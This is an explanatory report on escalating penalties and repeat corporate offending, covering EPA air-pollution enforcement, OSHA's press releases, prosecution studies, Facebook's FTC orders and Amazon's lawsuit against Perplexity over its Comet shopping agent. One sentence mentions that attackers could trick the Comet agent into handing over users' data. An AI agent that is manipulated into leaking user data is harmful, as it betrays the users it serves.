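With the flat fine, the repair saves the plant 80% of $125,000 in the second period, just enough to cover the cost of the repair. The fine in the first period achieves nothing, because the plant has not yet had a chance to repair anything. Fining the plant only when violations accumulate avoids this, but the fine has to be larger, because a plant that skips the repair has only a 50% chance of paying it, and a plant that attempts the repair still has a 10% chance. Under the last rule, which takes the plant's history into account, a plant that ignores the first violation will certainly pay, so threatening a $100,000 fine is enough, and the regulator never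 has to impose it.

Blundell and colleagues call this kind of rule dynamic enforcement. It resembles a warning letter with a deadline, since the first notice carries no penalty. But the example assumes that inspectors always find out what the plant did and that the regulator has committed to imposing the fine.

Escalating fines also help a regulator that does not know what repairs would cost each plant. Plants that can make repairs cheaply do so while fines are low, and the others put off repairs until they become high-priority violators. The regulator then needs heavy fines only for the plants that waited.

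### What would happen without escalation

The real programme is more complicated, so Blundell and colleagues built a larger model and fitted it to records of 107,705 plants in seven polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. About 88% of the plants never left compliance, and 4% were ever high priority violators. In the model, the regulator decides each quarter whether to inspect a plant, and the outcome may be a violation, a fine or a change of status. A plant that is out of compliance then decides whether to invest in pollution control. In the data, high priority violators that did not invest always kept that status the next quarter. Of those that did invest, 49% returned to compliance and 26% became regular violators.

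Blundell and colleagues inferred how burdensome investment was for a plant from how much it had to save in future fines before it would invest. Some regions and industries escalated mainly through fines and others mainly through inspections, so the researchers could estimate the burden of each separately. For the most common type of plant (44% of the total), an investment was as burdensome as a $450,000 fine, and an inspection as a $37,400 fine. Inspectors visited high priority violators in about 40% of quarters, so for violators of this type, inspections were as burdensome as about $14,800 in fines a quarter, compared with an average fine of about $8,000. Inspections were less burdensome for other plants, and some even seemed to benefit from them.

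Blundell and colleagues then simulated a policy that fined regular and high priority violators the same amount if they were in the same industry and region and could do similar harm. The high priority label also imposed no burden of its own. When total fines stayed constant, pollution damage rose by 164%, from $1.53 million to $4.04 million per plant per quarter, and the share of plants with high priority status rose from 1.4% to 31%. Plants invested only slightly less often, so the result seems to depend on which plants invested and when. In a second simulation, which held pollution damage constant instead, the average fine had to rise by 519%, from $320 to $1,980 per plant per quarter.

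Neither estimate is precise. The margin of error for damage without escalation runs from about $1.7 million to $6.4 million, and the 90% range for the necessary fine is $1,465 to $6,750. To hold damage constant, fines had to rise to nearly four times their former level for utilities but to about twelve times for mining.

In Blundell and colleagues' analysis, making the escalation steeper by doubling fines for high priority violators reduced pollution damage by only a further 3.3%. Charging every violator for the full extra damage it caused reduced pollution by 13.7%, but average fines were 173 times as high. Escalation allows more pollution than charging for full damage partly because it is deliberately lenient on first offences.

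The EPA never abolished escalation, so these figures depend on the model, which assumes that plants correctly predict how the regulator will react. The researchers also had to infer most investments from official records that a plant had resolved a violation, and they could not see small improvements in how plants operated. However, two studies of real enforcement are consistent with these results. In a separate natural experiment, Blundell found signs that the prospect of later penalties influences whether plants comply. Evans (2016), in *The Clean Air Act Watch List*, studied a list of high priority violators that had been slow to fix their problems. The chance of a violation fell by 10 to 15 percentage points after a plant first went on the list.

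The EPA intended the watch list for internal use, but reporters obtained it and began publishing names from it in late 2011. Local politicians and environmental groups then started paying attention to the listed plants, so the list became a source of publicity as well as a tool for inspectors.

### A press release as a penalty

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, has used publicity more deliberately. In May 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases went to local newspapers and trade publications. Only about 1% of inspections reached the threshold. David Michaels, who later ran OSHA, called the policy "regulation by shaming". Some offices had already been issuing such releases. When OSHA imposed $73,275 in penalties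 on a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, that April, the local paper reported the same day that the plant lacked standard guardrails, among other failings.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the threshold as a natural experiment. A workplace with $41,000 in penalties is probably much like one with $39,000, but OSHA is more likely to issue a press release about it. Employers could not easily aim for just below the threshold, because OSHA had told only its own staff about it. For workplaces just above and just below the threshold, Johnson compared what inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres.

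When the original penalty was just over the threshold, inspectors found about 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at nearby workplaces, a fall of about 17% from the average of 2.3. But OSHA's offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. If press releases caused the whole difference, each one prevented about 1.7 violations per inspection (0.40 ÷ 0.24), which is the 73% fall that Johnson reports.

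Johnson's estimates have a wide margin of error, from a fall in violations of about a fifth to their elimination. The improvement lasted the full three years. It was smaller over a wider area, about 30% for all workplaces within 50 kilometres. Workers at nearby workplaces also suffered fewer injuries.

Even a modest improvement adds up across many workplaces. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. This figure is less certain than the fall in violations. Johnson's 2017 draft reported the same 73% fall but put the equivalent at 40 or more inspections, on conservative assumptions. Press releases could not replace inspections, because OSHA had to find serious violations before it could publicise them.

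The effect on the publicised workplaces themselves is harder to establish. Their later inspections found 1.4 fewer violations, from an average of 2.5. But when Johnson left out inspections that followed a complaint, referral or accident, the fall was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant. The evidence is therefore stronger for general deterrence than for specific deterrence.

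### Whose reaction employers feared

Johnson thought employers mainly feared that bad publicity might lead their workers to demand safer conditions or higher pay, or to leave. Workers can make such demands more easily where unions are strong. A press release reduced violations within ten kilometres by about 75% in counties with an above-average share of unionised workplaces, but had no effect in other counties. Johnson found a similar pattern when comparing states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by preventing them from requiring workers to pay fees. Workplaces in strongly unionised areas improved even if they had no union themselves.

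This test is weaker than the main comparison. Because of the threshold, chance partly determined which workplaces got a press release, but areas with strong unions may differ from other areas in many ways. Johnson also considered whether employers had used the press releases to learn which rules OSHA was enforcing. If so, they should mainly have fixed the problems OSHA had described. But violations of those rules and violations of all other rules each fell by 0.22 per inspection. A general fear of inspectors could still explain that result, though it would not explain why unions mattered.

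Customers may have reacted too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, describes a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after an OSHA press release. It also quotes Johnson as saying company lawyers told OSHA's former director that their clients feared press releases more than fines. These anecdotes do not show how often customers leave, but they suggest that publicity sometimes hurts a company more than the fine does.

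Publicity can also punish a company before it has had a chance to defend itself. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised OSHA for making lurid appeals to emotion and for mentioning that some employers had insisted on an inspection warrant, which is their constitutional right. According to Safety+Health's *DOL guidance memo instructs OSHA to halt news releases about employer penalties*, the Labor Department told its agencies in September 2020 to stop publicising most penalties until they had achieved "a successful outcome". OSHA has since gone back to naming employers along with the fines it proposes. Because officials can change the publicity policy by memo, it is a less dependable threat than a penalty written into law.

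### Which conditions AI companies share

The EPA inspected compliant plants about once every three years and high-priority violators more than once a year, so a plant that ignored a violation could expect inspectors to return. Few AI companies face routine inspections. Regulators more often hear about a problem from a complaint, a lawsuit or a journalist, and they may not look again after closing the case. Publicity can work with fewer inspections, such as those by OSHA and its state counterparts, which reached less than 1% of workplaces in 2016.

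Escalating penalties also require a shared record of violations. Many state and regional offices enforce the Clean Air Act, but they report to the same national database, and a plant's status reflects all its unresolved violations. An AI company might receive warnings from a publisher, a rival and privacy regulators in several countries, but each keeps its own count, so the company can treat every warning as its first.

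Air pollution rules also leave less room for argument. Blundell and colleagues cite research showing that plants successfully contest fewer than 4% of their fines. AI companies often dispute whether copying articles or collecting photographs is illegal, and they sometimes win. If penalties rose with every warning, some companies would pay larger fines because of warnings about lawful conduct. A regulator could avoid this by counting only violations that it or a court had confirmed, but waiting for a final ruling would delay the larger fines and weaken the threat.

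High priority violators could regain good standing by fixing the problem. An AI company can likewise fix a crawler that ignores robots.txt, but it is much harder to undo the training of a model on disputed material. The prospect of higher fines might still influence how the company trains its next model, though it could do little about the one already released.

OSHA's press releases probably worked in part because local managers learned something new from them. There are only a few leading AI developers, and their lawyers already follow one another's cases, so they might not learn much from another press release. Hospitals, shops and employers that deploy AI are more like the workplaces Johnson studied, because there are many of them and they may not have heard what happened to a similar organisation nearby.

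### Staff, customers and investors

The workers in Johnson's study were at risk from the violations. Engineers at an AI company usually are not harmed when it copies articles or photographs, so they have less reason to object. They may have more power if they do, because skilled researchers are hard to replace and can move to a rival. In the American Economic Association interview *Regulation by shaming* (2020), Johnson noted that workers at Google and Starbucks were using social media to publicise their employers' bad practices, and suggested this as a subject for future research. The nearest equivalent to an unsafe workplace is a deployer that uses AI to monitor or schedule its own employees, who would have a personal reason to object and some ability to put pressure on their employer.

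Business customers might react as Starbucks did, particularly if they can easily switch suppliers or fear that they could be liable too. But customers sometimes benefit from the conduct that a regulator wants to stop. A chatbot trained on more copied articles may give better answers, and people who use it for free may not care how the company obtained the articles. They are more likely to leave if the company harms them, for example by leaking their conversations.

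Investors would care mostly about the effect on profits. Coffee's remark that cash fines seem to raise share prices suggests that publicity about a small fine could even reassure them. They would have more reason to worry if the regulator also announced the fine for the company's next violation.

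## Companies that break the law again after paying

Threatening repeat offenders with higher fines works only if someone imposes them. The EPA does impose them, but American prosecutors seem to go easier on large companies they have prosecuted before. Lund and Sarin (2021), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, compared public companies that faced one federal prosecution between 2001 and 2018 with those that faced several. The repeat offenders paid more in dollars but far less relative to their size. They made up about 19% of the companies, although other ways of counting give rates from 1% to 100%.

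### What counts as reoffending

To calculate a reoffending rate, a researcher divides the number of companies sanctioned again by the number sanctioned at least once. The rate depends on how the researcher counts companies and offences. HSBC, a British bank, made a deal with American prosecutors in 2012 over money laundering for drug cartels, another in 2018 over fraud in currency trading, and a third in 2019 over helping clients evade tax. It is a repeat offender if any crime counts, but not if a later crime must resemble an earlier one. Researchers must also decide whether to count a subsidiary's offences against its parent company, and whether one long-running practice is a single offence. For example, several European regulators have fined Clearview AI, a face-search company, over the same collection of photographs.

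The order of offences and fines matters most in cartel cases, where rival companies secretly agree on prices. A company that belongs to three cartels at once may be fined for all three within a few years without ever having joined a cartel after being punished. FREE Policy Briefs reports that the European Commission fined 510 companies between 1998 and 2014. It fined 89 of them more than once, but only five started a new cartel after paying a fine for an earlier one.

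The table compares these figures with three other counts. The bribery figures come from Today's General Counsel's *How Big Is the Risk of FCPA Recidivism?* (2021). The last row comes from a study by Burns and colleagues, as summarised in *Exploring corporate violations through public data* (Oberheim, Davies and colleagues, 2025).

| Companies counted | What made one a repeat offender | Number | Rate |
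|---|---|---|---|
| 510 fined for cartels in the EU | Started a cartel after a fine for another | 5 | 1% |
| The same 510 | Started a cartel after an investigation into another | 10 | 2% |
| The same 510 | Received fines for more than one cartel | 89 | 17% |
| 240 pursued in the US for foreign bribery | Faced a second foreign bribery case | 13 | 5% |
| 272 public companies prosecuted in the US | Faced a second federal prosecution for any crime | 51 | 19% |
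| 50 of the largest US companies | Received repeated penalties of any kind within five years | 50 | 100% |

American officials have long argued that cartel fines work and that the broad definition is misleading. Barnett, Hammond and Werden (2011) wrote *Recidivism Eliminated* in reply to John Connor, a professor who had written that cartel reoffending was common and apparently rising fast. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Serial Offenders* (2015) also argued that repeat sanctions generally do not mean that a company has offended again. Four lawyers renewed the argument in January 2026, saying that true reoffending is uncommon in the United States, according to *Antitrust Recidivism* (2026), a summary from their law firm, Morrison Foerster. They point out that a company under investigation has good reason to disclose other cartels it belonged to at the same time, which leads to further prosecutions.

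The American figures in FREE Policy Briefs give this some support. A preliminary count for 1961 to 2013 found 113 companies with more than one cartel offence, but only 14 that had started a cartel after an investigation into another. Prosecutors indicted none of the 14 again in the 2000s. Hausfeld's *99 Antitrust Problems*, from a law firm that represents cartel victims, notes that scholars who use the broader definition find a serious problem in both the United States and Europe.

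The narrow definition is the better test of whether a fine deterred the company that paid it. But it counts only the cartels that authorities discover, so a company that has become better at hiding its cartels looks like one that has reformed. The bribery figures have the same problem. Today's General Counsel suggests that the 13 repeaters, which include Halliburton, IBM and Novartis, thought they were unlikely to be caught again. If they were right, other companies may have bribed again without appearing in the count.

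### Why time and size change the rate

A company prosecuted in the last year of a study has hardly any time to reoffend before the study ends. Earlier convictions can be missed too. Lund and Sarin's records began in 2001, so a company convicted in 1999 and charged again in 2003 would look like a first offender. Over time, more companies had a visible record, so the share of prosecutions involving repeat offenders would tend to rise even if nobody's conduct changed. That share rose from 7% in 2010 to 28% in 2011 and 50% in 2015. Lund and Sarin argue that the 2011 jump was too sudden to be explained this way. However, prosecutors were also bringing fewer cases overall and pursued large banks more often after the financial crisis, so the increase may partly reflect whom they chose to prosecute.

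Large companies also have more chances to offend. Suppose prosecutions occur at random, at a rate of one per century for every 10,000 employees. Over the 18 years of Lund and Sarin's study, a company with 200,000 employees could expect 3.6 prosecutions, while one with 2,000 could expect 0.036. Among companies prosecuted at least once, about 90% of the large ones would be prosecuted again during the study, compared with 2% of the small ones. The difference would come entirely from size, since employees at both are equally honest in this example.

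*Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) cites pollution research in which companies with more facilities committed more violations in total but fewer per facility. A regulator that ranks companies by number of past violations will therefore tend to put the largest at the top, whether or not they are the least careful.

### Larger companies and relatively smaller fines

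Lund and Sarin began with 384 prosecutions of public companies and matched most of them to financial records. To avoid counting the same misconduct twice, they merged cases that a company settled within a year of each other over the same conduct. They then compared the average penalties of one-time and repeat offenders, including restitution and forfeited profits as well as fines.

| | One-time offenders | Repeat offenders |
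|---|---|---|
| Penalty | $122 million | $256 million |
| Penalty as a share of assets | 16.84% | 0.22% |
| Penalty as a share of revenue | 19.28% | 0.55% |
| Penalty as a share of market value | 19.67% | 0.42% |

A few very small companies with ruinous fines could explain much of the gap by pulling up the average percentage for one-time offenders. But the pattern also appeared among the repeat offenders alone. Their fines rose in dollars from one offence to the next, but the later ones were smaller than the first as a share of assets or revenue. Prosecutors were also less likely to require an outside monitor or regular audits after a later offence. The EPA, by contrast, treats its high priority violators more strictly.

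Lund and Sarin suggest several reasons why repeat offenders paid smaller fines relative to their assets. The later crimes may have been unrelated or less harmful, or the companies may have become better at negotiating. There may also be a practical upper limit on fines, set by statute or by what prosecutors consider politically possible. A fine of 16% of Volkswagen's assets, about the share the average one-time offender paid, would have been $81 billion.

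It is less clear that these fines were too small to deter. In Becker's model, a company compares the expected penalty with what it gains from the offence, not with everything it owns. A fine of $256 million, if certain, should deter a scheme that earns $50 million, however rich the company is. Larger companies need larger fines only if they gain more from the offence. Lund and Sarin think larger companies generally do more harm, because they can cheat more customers, but they could not measure the harm or the gain in each case. They conclude that fines alone are unlikely to deter the largest companies, and want prosecutors to pursue executives who allow their subordinates to commit crimes.

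Oberheim and colleagues found a similar pattern in civil and regulatory penalties. They used Violation Tracker, a public database of penalties against companies, which listed 7,693 financial violations in the United States and 3,046 in Britain from 2010 to 2023. In 84 American cases from 2023 with revenue figures, the size of the penalty had a correlation of only 0.06 with the company's revenue and 0.06 with its net assets. If penalties hardly rise with revenue, they will usually be a smaller share of revenue for larger companies.

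An industry-wide reoffending rate cannot be calculated from the database, because it leaves out companies with no violations. It also excludes penalties below $5,000, and a single entry may cover many separate breaches. Oberheim and colleagues wanted to study how companies' conduct changes as they age, but concluded that the public records were too uneven to support much more than description.

### A few persistent offenders

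Kluin and colleagues reviewed 33 studies that each covered at least five years of corporate offending. They borrowed the idea of a "criminal career" from research on individuals, and asked how many companies offend, how often, in what ways and for how long. The findings differed on whether most companies offend, perhaps because the studies covered different companies, offences and kinds of legal action, and because official records miss many offences. The findings were much more consistent on how unevenly offences are spread among companies.

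In one study of 3,385 large American companies from 1996 to 2013, nearly 85% had no cases against them or almost none. Another 12.5% offended occasionally and only 2.9% offended often, and even they offended less often over time. Among 567 Dutch companies that handle dangerous chemicals, 11% committed a third of the violations that inspectors found.

Inspectors may cause some of this concentration. When they find a serious violation, they usually return to see whether the company has fixed it, and they may find others on that visit. Kluin and colleagues also describe a workplace safety study that compared companies with each other and found that those with more past violations had more later ones. But when the researchers followed the same companies over time, violations fell in the following years, so a company can be worse than its competitors and still be improving.

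The evidence on whether punishment prevents reoffending is mixed. Sally Simpson and Christopher Koper followed 38 companies charged with serious antitrust violations between 1928 and 1981. They found some signs that companies reoffended less after a guilty verdict, and after Congress made antitrust crimes felonies instead of misdemeanours, but these results were not robust. Industry characteristics had a much stronger effect than the risk or consequences of punishment. In a later study, they found that companies offended less after replacing their chief executive.

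Hunter studied 2,952 companies that broke environmental law in England and found no link between a fine for the first offence and the chance of another. Large companies had almost three times the odds of reoffending, and companies less than about three years old at their first offence had 1.7 times the odds of older ones. The Environment Agency did not fine companies at random, so fines may have prevented some offences by companies that were otherwise more likely to reoffend. The results for industry and age are relevant to AI, where many companies are young and competition is intense. If competitive pressure causes the offence, punishing one company does not remove that pressure.

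### Deals instead of convictions

Prosecutors who want to reform a company as well as fine it often use a deferred prosecution agreement. Under a related arrangement, the non-prosecution agreement, they file no charges. The company typically pays, admits the facts, improves its compliance programme and sometimes accepts an independent monitor, usually for two or three years. If it breaks the agreement, prosecutors can bring the original case. The Justice Department made fewer than five such deals a year before 2003, when it began to encourage them, and more than 40 in some later years. Officials argue that a convicted company could lose its licences or government contracts, which would harm innocent employees.

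Claypool (2019), in *Soft on Corporate Crime*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, identified 38 companies that faced new federal criminal enforcement after one of these deals. Thirty-six of them had appeared on a list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. Claypool concluded that the deals do not prevent reoffending, but did not report how many companies had signed one, so the rate of reoffending can only be estimated. The report counted 535 agreements, of which the 38 companies had signed 78. If each of the other 457 was with a different company, the rate would be 38 out of 495, or about 8%. It would be higher if some of those agreements covered several parts of the same company. Even an exact rate would not show whether convictions would have worked better.

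Claypool found only seven cases in which prosecutors had penalised a company for breaking its agreement. They extended the agreement in four cases and prosecuted in three. Yet 12 of the 38 companies faced a new case before an earlier agreement had expired, and nine more faced one within 18 months after it ended. Some of these cases may have concerned older conduct, as with overlapping cartels. But a company looking at this record would have had little reason to fear that prosecutors would revive the original charges.

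Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment: Corporate Criminal Prosecution and Corporate Misconduct*, examined American public companies before and after they settled their first federal case, and compared those that made deals with those that pleaded guilty. Claypool's figures did not allow this comparison. About 12% of the companies had more than one settlement. This is lower than the rate Lund and Sarin found using the same registry of prosecutions, probably in part because Shirley left out foreign companies.

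Companies that made deals were less likely to face another federal prosecution or an accounting case from the Securities and Exchange Commission afterwards. Shirley found no similar improvement after guilty pleas. But companies that made deals became more likely to violate federal, state and local regulations. In cases of financial crime, companies that pleaded guilty were more likely to have weak internal controls later than those that made deals, but both groups more often had to correct their published accounts.

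One possible explanation is that the reforms in these deals concentrate on the crimes prosecutors care about and neglect everything else. The effect of monitoring may also fade. Shirley cites research by Gallo and colleagues in which companies committed fewer regulatory violations while they had a monitor, and more after the monitor left. Prosecutors decide who gets a deal and do not publish their reasons. They may offer deals to companies that already seem likely to reform, so Shirley describes the results as associations, not effects of the settlement.

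### Facebook and the Federal Trade Commission

Facebook, now called Meta, paid a very large penalty for breaking an earlier order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. In November 2011 the FTC accused the company of deceiving users about their privacy. Among other things, Facebook had changed its website so that information some users had marked as private, such as their list of friends, became public. The company settled without paying anything, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can seek a fine if the company later breaks an order.

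The order became final in August 2012 and was to last 20 years. It prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' consent before sharing their information more widely than their settings allowed. An outside firm had to assess its privacy programme every two years. As in Blundell and colleagues' example of a warning with a deadline, Facebook paid nothing for the first offence but risked a large penalty for another.

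According to the FTC's later complaint, Facebook removed a privacy notice four months after the order took effect. The notice had told users that apps used by their friends could obtain their information, and Facebook kept sharing that information after removing the notice. One such app, a personality quiz installed by about 270,000 people, collected data on as many as 87 million. Some of that data reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The outside assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, nevertheless reported in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working. The FTC announced an investigation only after newspapers published the story in March 2018.

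In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the FTC's case. The complaint also alleged that the company had used phone numbers supplied for security to target advertising, and had made misleading statements about face recognition. The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, compared with an average of 0.55% for the repeat offenders Lund and Sarin studied. A new order required the company to set up a privacy committee of independent directors and to review new products. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify compliance regularly and could face personal penalties for a false certification. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it left Facebook's advertising business largely intact. The majority thought a court would probably have imposed less and taken years to do so.

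Investors reacted calmly to the penalty. Facebook had told them in April to expect one of $3 billion to $5 billion, and its shares rose almost 6% the next day, though it reported strong revenue at the same time. When news of the $5 billion settlement leaked on 12 July, the shares rose a further 1.8%, adding about $10 billion to the company's value, twice the penalty. The price already reflected investors' expectations, so this rise doesn't show that the fine cost shareholders nothing. It suggests that they had feared something worse, such as restrictions on how Facebook used data. The shares had fallen almost 7% in one day because of the newspaper reports of March 2018, but recovered within two months.

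The company did change some of its conduct. It expanded its privacy staff and reviews, and by early 2025 said it had spent more than $8 billion on the programme since 2019. In 2021 it switched off Facebook's face-recognition system and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. The FTC's order may have contributed to that decision, but so may a $650 million settlement with users in Illinois, where state law lets people sue over the collection of such data.

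In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the new order as well. It proposed restrictions on the business instead of another fine. These would bar Meta from profiting from data on users under 18, and from launching new products until an assessor had confirmed that its privacy programme met the order's requirements. Meta disputed the accusations and went to court to stop the FTC from changing the settlement without its consent.

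Whether Facebook (now Meta) reoffended after paying its $5 billion settlement depends on the accusation. The FTC alleged that a flaw in Messenger Kids, a chat app, had let children talk to people their parents had not approved, but that problem ended in 2019, before the settlement order took effect. It also alleged that some outside apps kept access to users' data until mid-2020, a few months after a court approved the order. Its third complaint was that the assessor had found gaps in the privacy programme, which Meta had expanded as the settlement required.

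## Amazon's warnings, block and lawsuit against Perplexity

When the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, it could rely on an order the company had agreed to. A private company usually has nothing comparable unless it can persuade a court to issue an order. Between November 2024 and October 2025, Amazon warned Perplexity, an AI search company, at least five times about AI agents that shopped in Amazon's online store. It also tried to block the agents with a technical barrier, and then it sued. In March 2026 a judge decided that Perplexity was probably breaking the law, but in August an appeals court decided that it probably wasn't violating the computer crime laws Amazon had relied on.

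### How Comet's assistant shops on Amazon

Perplexity released a web browser called Comet in July 2025, at first only to subscribers who paid $200 a month. Comet works much like Google Chrome and runs on the user's computer, but it includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. A user with an Amazon account can ask the Assistant to find and buy a product. According to the appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

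Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short line of text called a user-agent string. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, which summarises Amazon's complaint, Comet sent the same string as Chrome even when the Assistant was doing the shopping. Amazon's engineers therefore had to analyse network traffic and browser data to look for other differences between the agent and human customers. Amazon said other browsers with AI agents use distinctive strings.

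Kaba (2025) wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity's chief executive, that security researchers had found that attackers could trick Comet into handing over users' data, and that Amazon could not manage this risk if it could not see the agent. Perplexity has said that Comet stores login details only on the user's device. Kaba also complained that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method and did not let customers add a product to an existing delivery.

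Amazon's complaint also mentioned advertising. Advertisers pay for people to see their ads, so Amazon has to find and exclude ads shown only to an agent. Agents could also threaten Amazon's advertising business if customers stopped browsing. Amazon earned about $68 billion from advertising in 2025, roughly a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

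Kaba asked Perplexity to make its agents identify themselves and to respect whatever Amazon then decided about them. Complying would have let Amazon block the Assistant at any time, so Perplexity had a commercial reason to refuse even if it had nothing else to hide.

### Five warnings and a block

The earliest warning seems to have worked for a while. In November 2024 Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected that this broke its Prime membership terms and would make returns hard for customers. According to Kaba, Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies agreed on terms. Amazon could presumably have closed those accounts, so Perplexity had little to gain from refusing. The Assistant, by contrast, used customers' own accounts, which Amazon could not close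 without losing the customers.

The table gives the sequence according to Amazon's letter and complaint.

| Date | What Amazon did | What Perplexity did next, by Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Objected to Buy with Pro | Agreed to stop |
| 4 August 2025 | Told Perplexity's chief business officer that Comet's agent could not operate in the store | Denied that Comet was "agentic" |
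| 19 August 2025 | Blocked the Assistant from customers' accounts | Released an update within 24 hours that restored access |
| 12 September 2025 | Complained to the chief executive | Carried on |
| 29 September 2025 | Complained to him again | Made Comet free for everyone on 2 October |
| 31 October 2025 | Sent a cease-and-desist letter | Carried on, and publicly accused Amazon of bullying |
| 4 November 2025 | Sued and asked for a preliminary injunction | Fought the case |

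The appeals court's opinion supports the broad outline of events. Smith wrote that Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that the company's AI products could not enter the store, and that Amazon repeated this after the launch. But the two sides dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the Assistant identified itself after the August block. The timing hints that it did, though software companies release updates often, and the appeals judges did not settle the question. A deliberate change would mean that Perplexity understood Amazon was trying to keep it out and evaded the block, while an unintended one would show only that the block was fragile.

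Perplexity had received four earlier warnings from Amazon without a lawsuit, so it had some reason to doubt that Amazon would go to court. Amazon sent its final letter on a Friday, demanding an answer by five o'clock the following Monday, and sued on Tuesday.

### Why a private letter could have legal force

Kaba based the demand on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking that dates from 1984, and on a similar Californian law. Under the federal Act, a company can sue someone who intentionally accesses its computers without authorisation, obtains information from them and causes losses of at least $5,000 in a year. Amazon argued that it had told Perplexity plainly, several times, that Perplexity had no authorisation.

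Its main precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. It ran a promotion that rewarded users for inviting others to join, and caused messages to be sent to users' friends through Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block Power's access, but Power continued. The judges accepted that Power could at first have mistaken its users' consent for permission to use Facebook's computers. They held it liable for continuing after the letter, and wrote that "technological gamesmanship" was no excuse once Facebook had withdrawn permission.

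If the same reasoning applied to Perplexity, a letter that created no duty of its own could still turn lawful shopping into unauthorised access. But courts had hardly considered who is responsible for an AI agent's actions, so nobody could be sure that it applied, and Perplexity's lawyers could reasonably have thought in 2025 that Amazon was wrong about the law.

When the law is this unsettled, the recipient of a private demand mainly learns what the sender wants and how far the sender may go to get it. If companies had to obey every demand until a court ruled, a large company could halt a smaller rival by sending a letter, but companies that can safely ignore demands keep whatever they earn during months or years of litigation. A preliminary injunction can protect both sides, because the court may require the plaintiff to post a bond to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to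 be wrong.

### An injunction that never took effect

Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026, after indicating at a hearing that the decision was close. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Perplexity had to keep its agents out of those accounts and destroy the customer data it had obtained through them, but Comet could still use the rest of the web (PPC Land, 2026).

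Perplexity's arguments against the injunction give some idea of how much it valued delay. It told Chesney that an order would end its "first-mover advantage" in AI-assisted shopping, drive away users, shrink its market share and hold back improvements to Comet. It also said it would lose its whole multimillion-dollar investment in the browser, and asked for a bond of $1 billion. Chesney required no bond. Perplexity had based the figure on the value of the entire company, although the order affected only one use of one product, and had not shown what that use was worth.

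A first-mover advantage lasts only until competitors catch up, so a company that waits for permission may have little left to gain by the time it comes. Chesney ruled seven months after Amazon's first complaint about Comet. In those months Perplexity opened the browser to everyone and could build a following before larger companies released similar products. The delay therefore made carrying on more profitable for Perplexity, as well as reducing the weight of any future penalty.

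Damages alone would probably not have outweighed the value of a lead in a new market. Amazon put its losses at "well in excess of $260,000". Even if Perplexity had been certain to pay ten times that, $2.6 million would have been a modest price for the lead. An injunction was a more serious threat because it would have ended the lead. But lawyers who oppose an injunction have every reason to describe the loss as enormous, and Perplexity's arguments in court do not prove that it had made this calculation when it ignored Amazon's warnings.

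Perplexity did not have to give up its lead in March either. Chesney refused to suspend the injunction for the whole appeal, but she delayed it for seven days so that Perplexity could ask the Ninth Circuit for a suspension. The appeals court paused the injunction temporarily, then suspended it until the appeal was over. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported the decision on 17 March, the day the order would have taken effect. Because of these suspensions, the injunction never kept Comet out of Amazon accounts, although Rijo (2026) later wrote in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that it had.

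### Who "accesses" Amazon's computers

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026, exactly a year after Amazon's first complaint about Comet. The federal Act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. The three judges reasoned that "whoever" means a person, and that the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool. They then had to decide whether Perplexity used that tool to access Amazon's computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had treated access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one.

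The judges found the clearest account of the technology in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed in support of Perplexity with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and others. According to the brief, the browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant then analyses the displayed page and may send information about it to Perplexity's servers, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

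Amazon reasonably objected that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's, since Perplexity's servers direct how the Assistant navigates the store and the company had itself described the Assistant as behaving "like an efficient human shopper". The judges gave weight to the Act being mainly a criminal law. Courts interpret ambiguous criminal laws in favour of the defendant, and on Amazon's interpretation, customers who used Comet might be guilty of helping Perplexity commit a crime. At the hearing in June, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, one judge had already worried about the "unintended consequences" of siding with Amazon.

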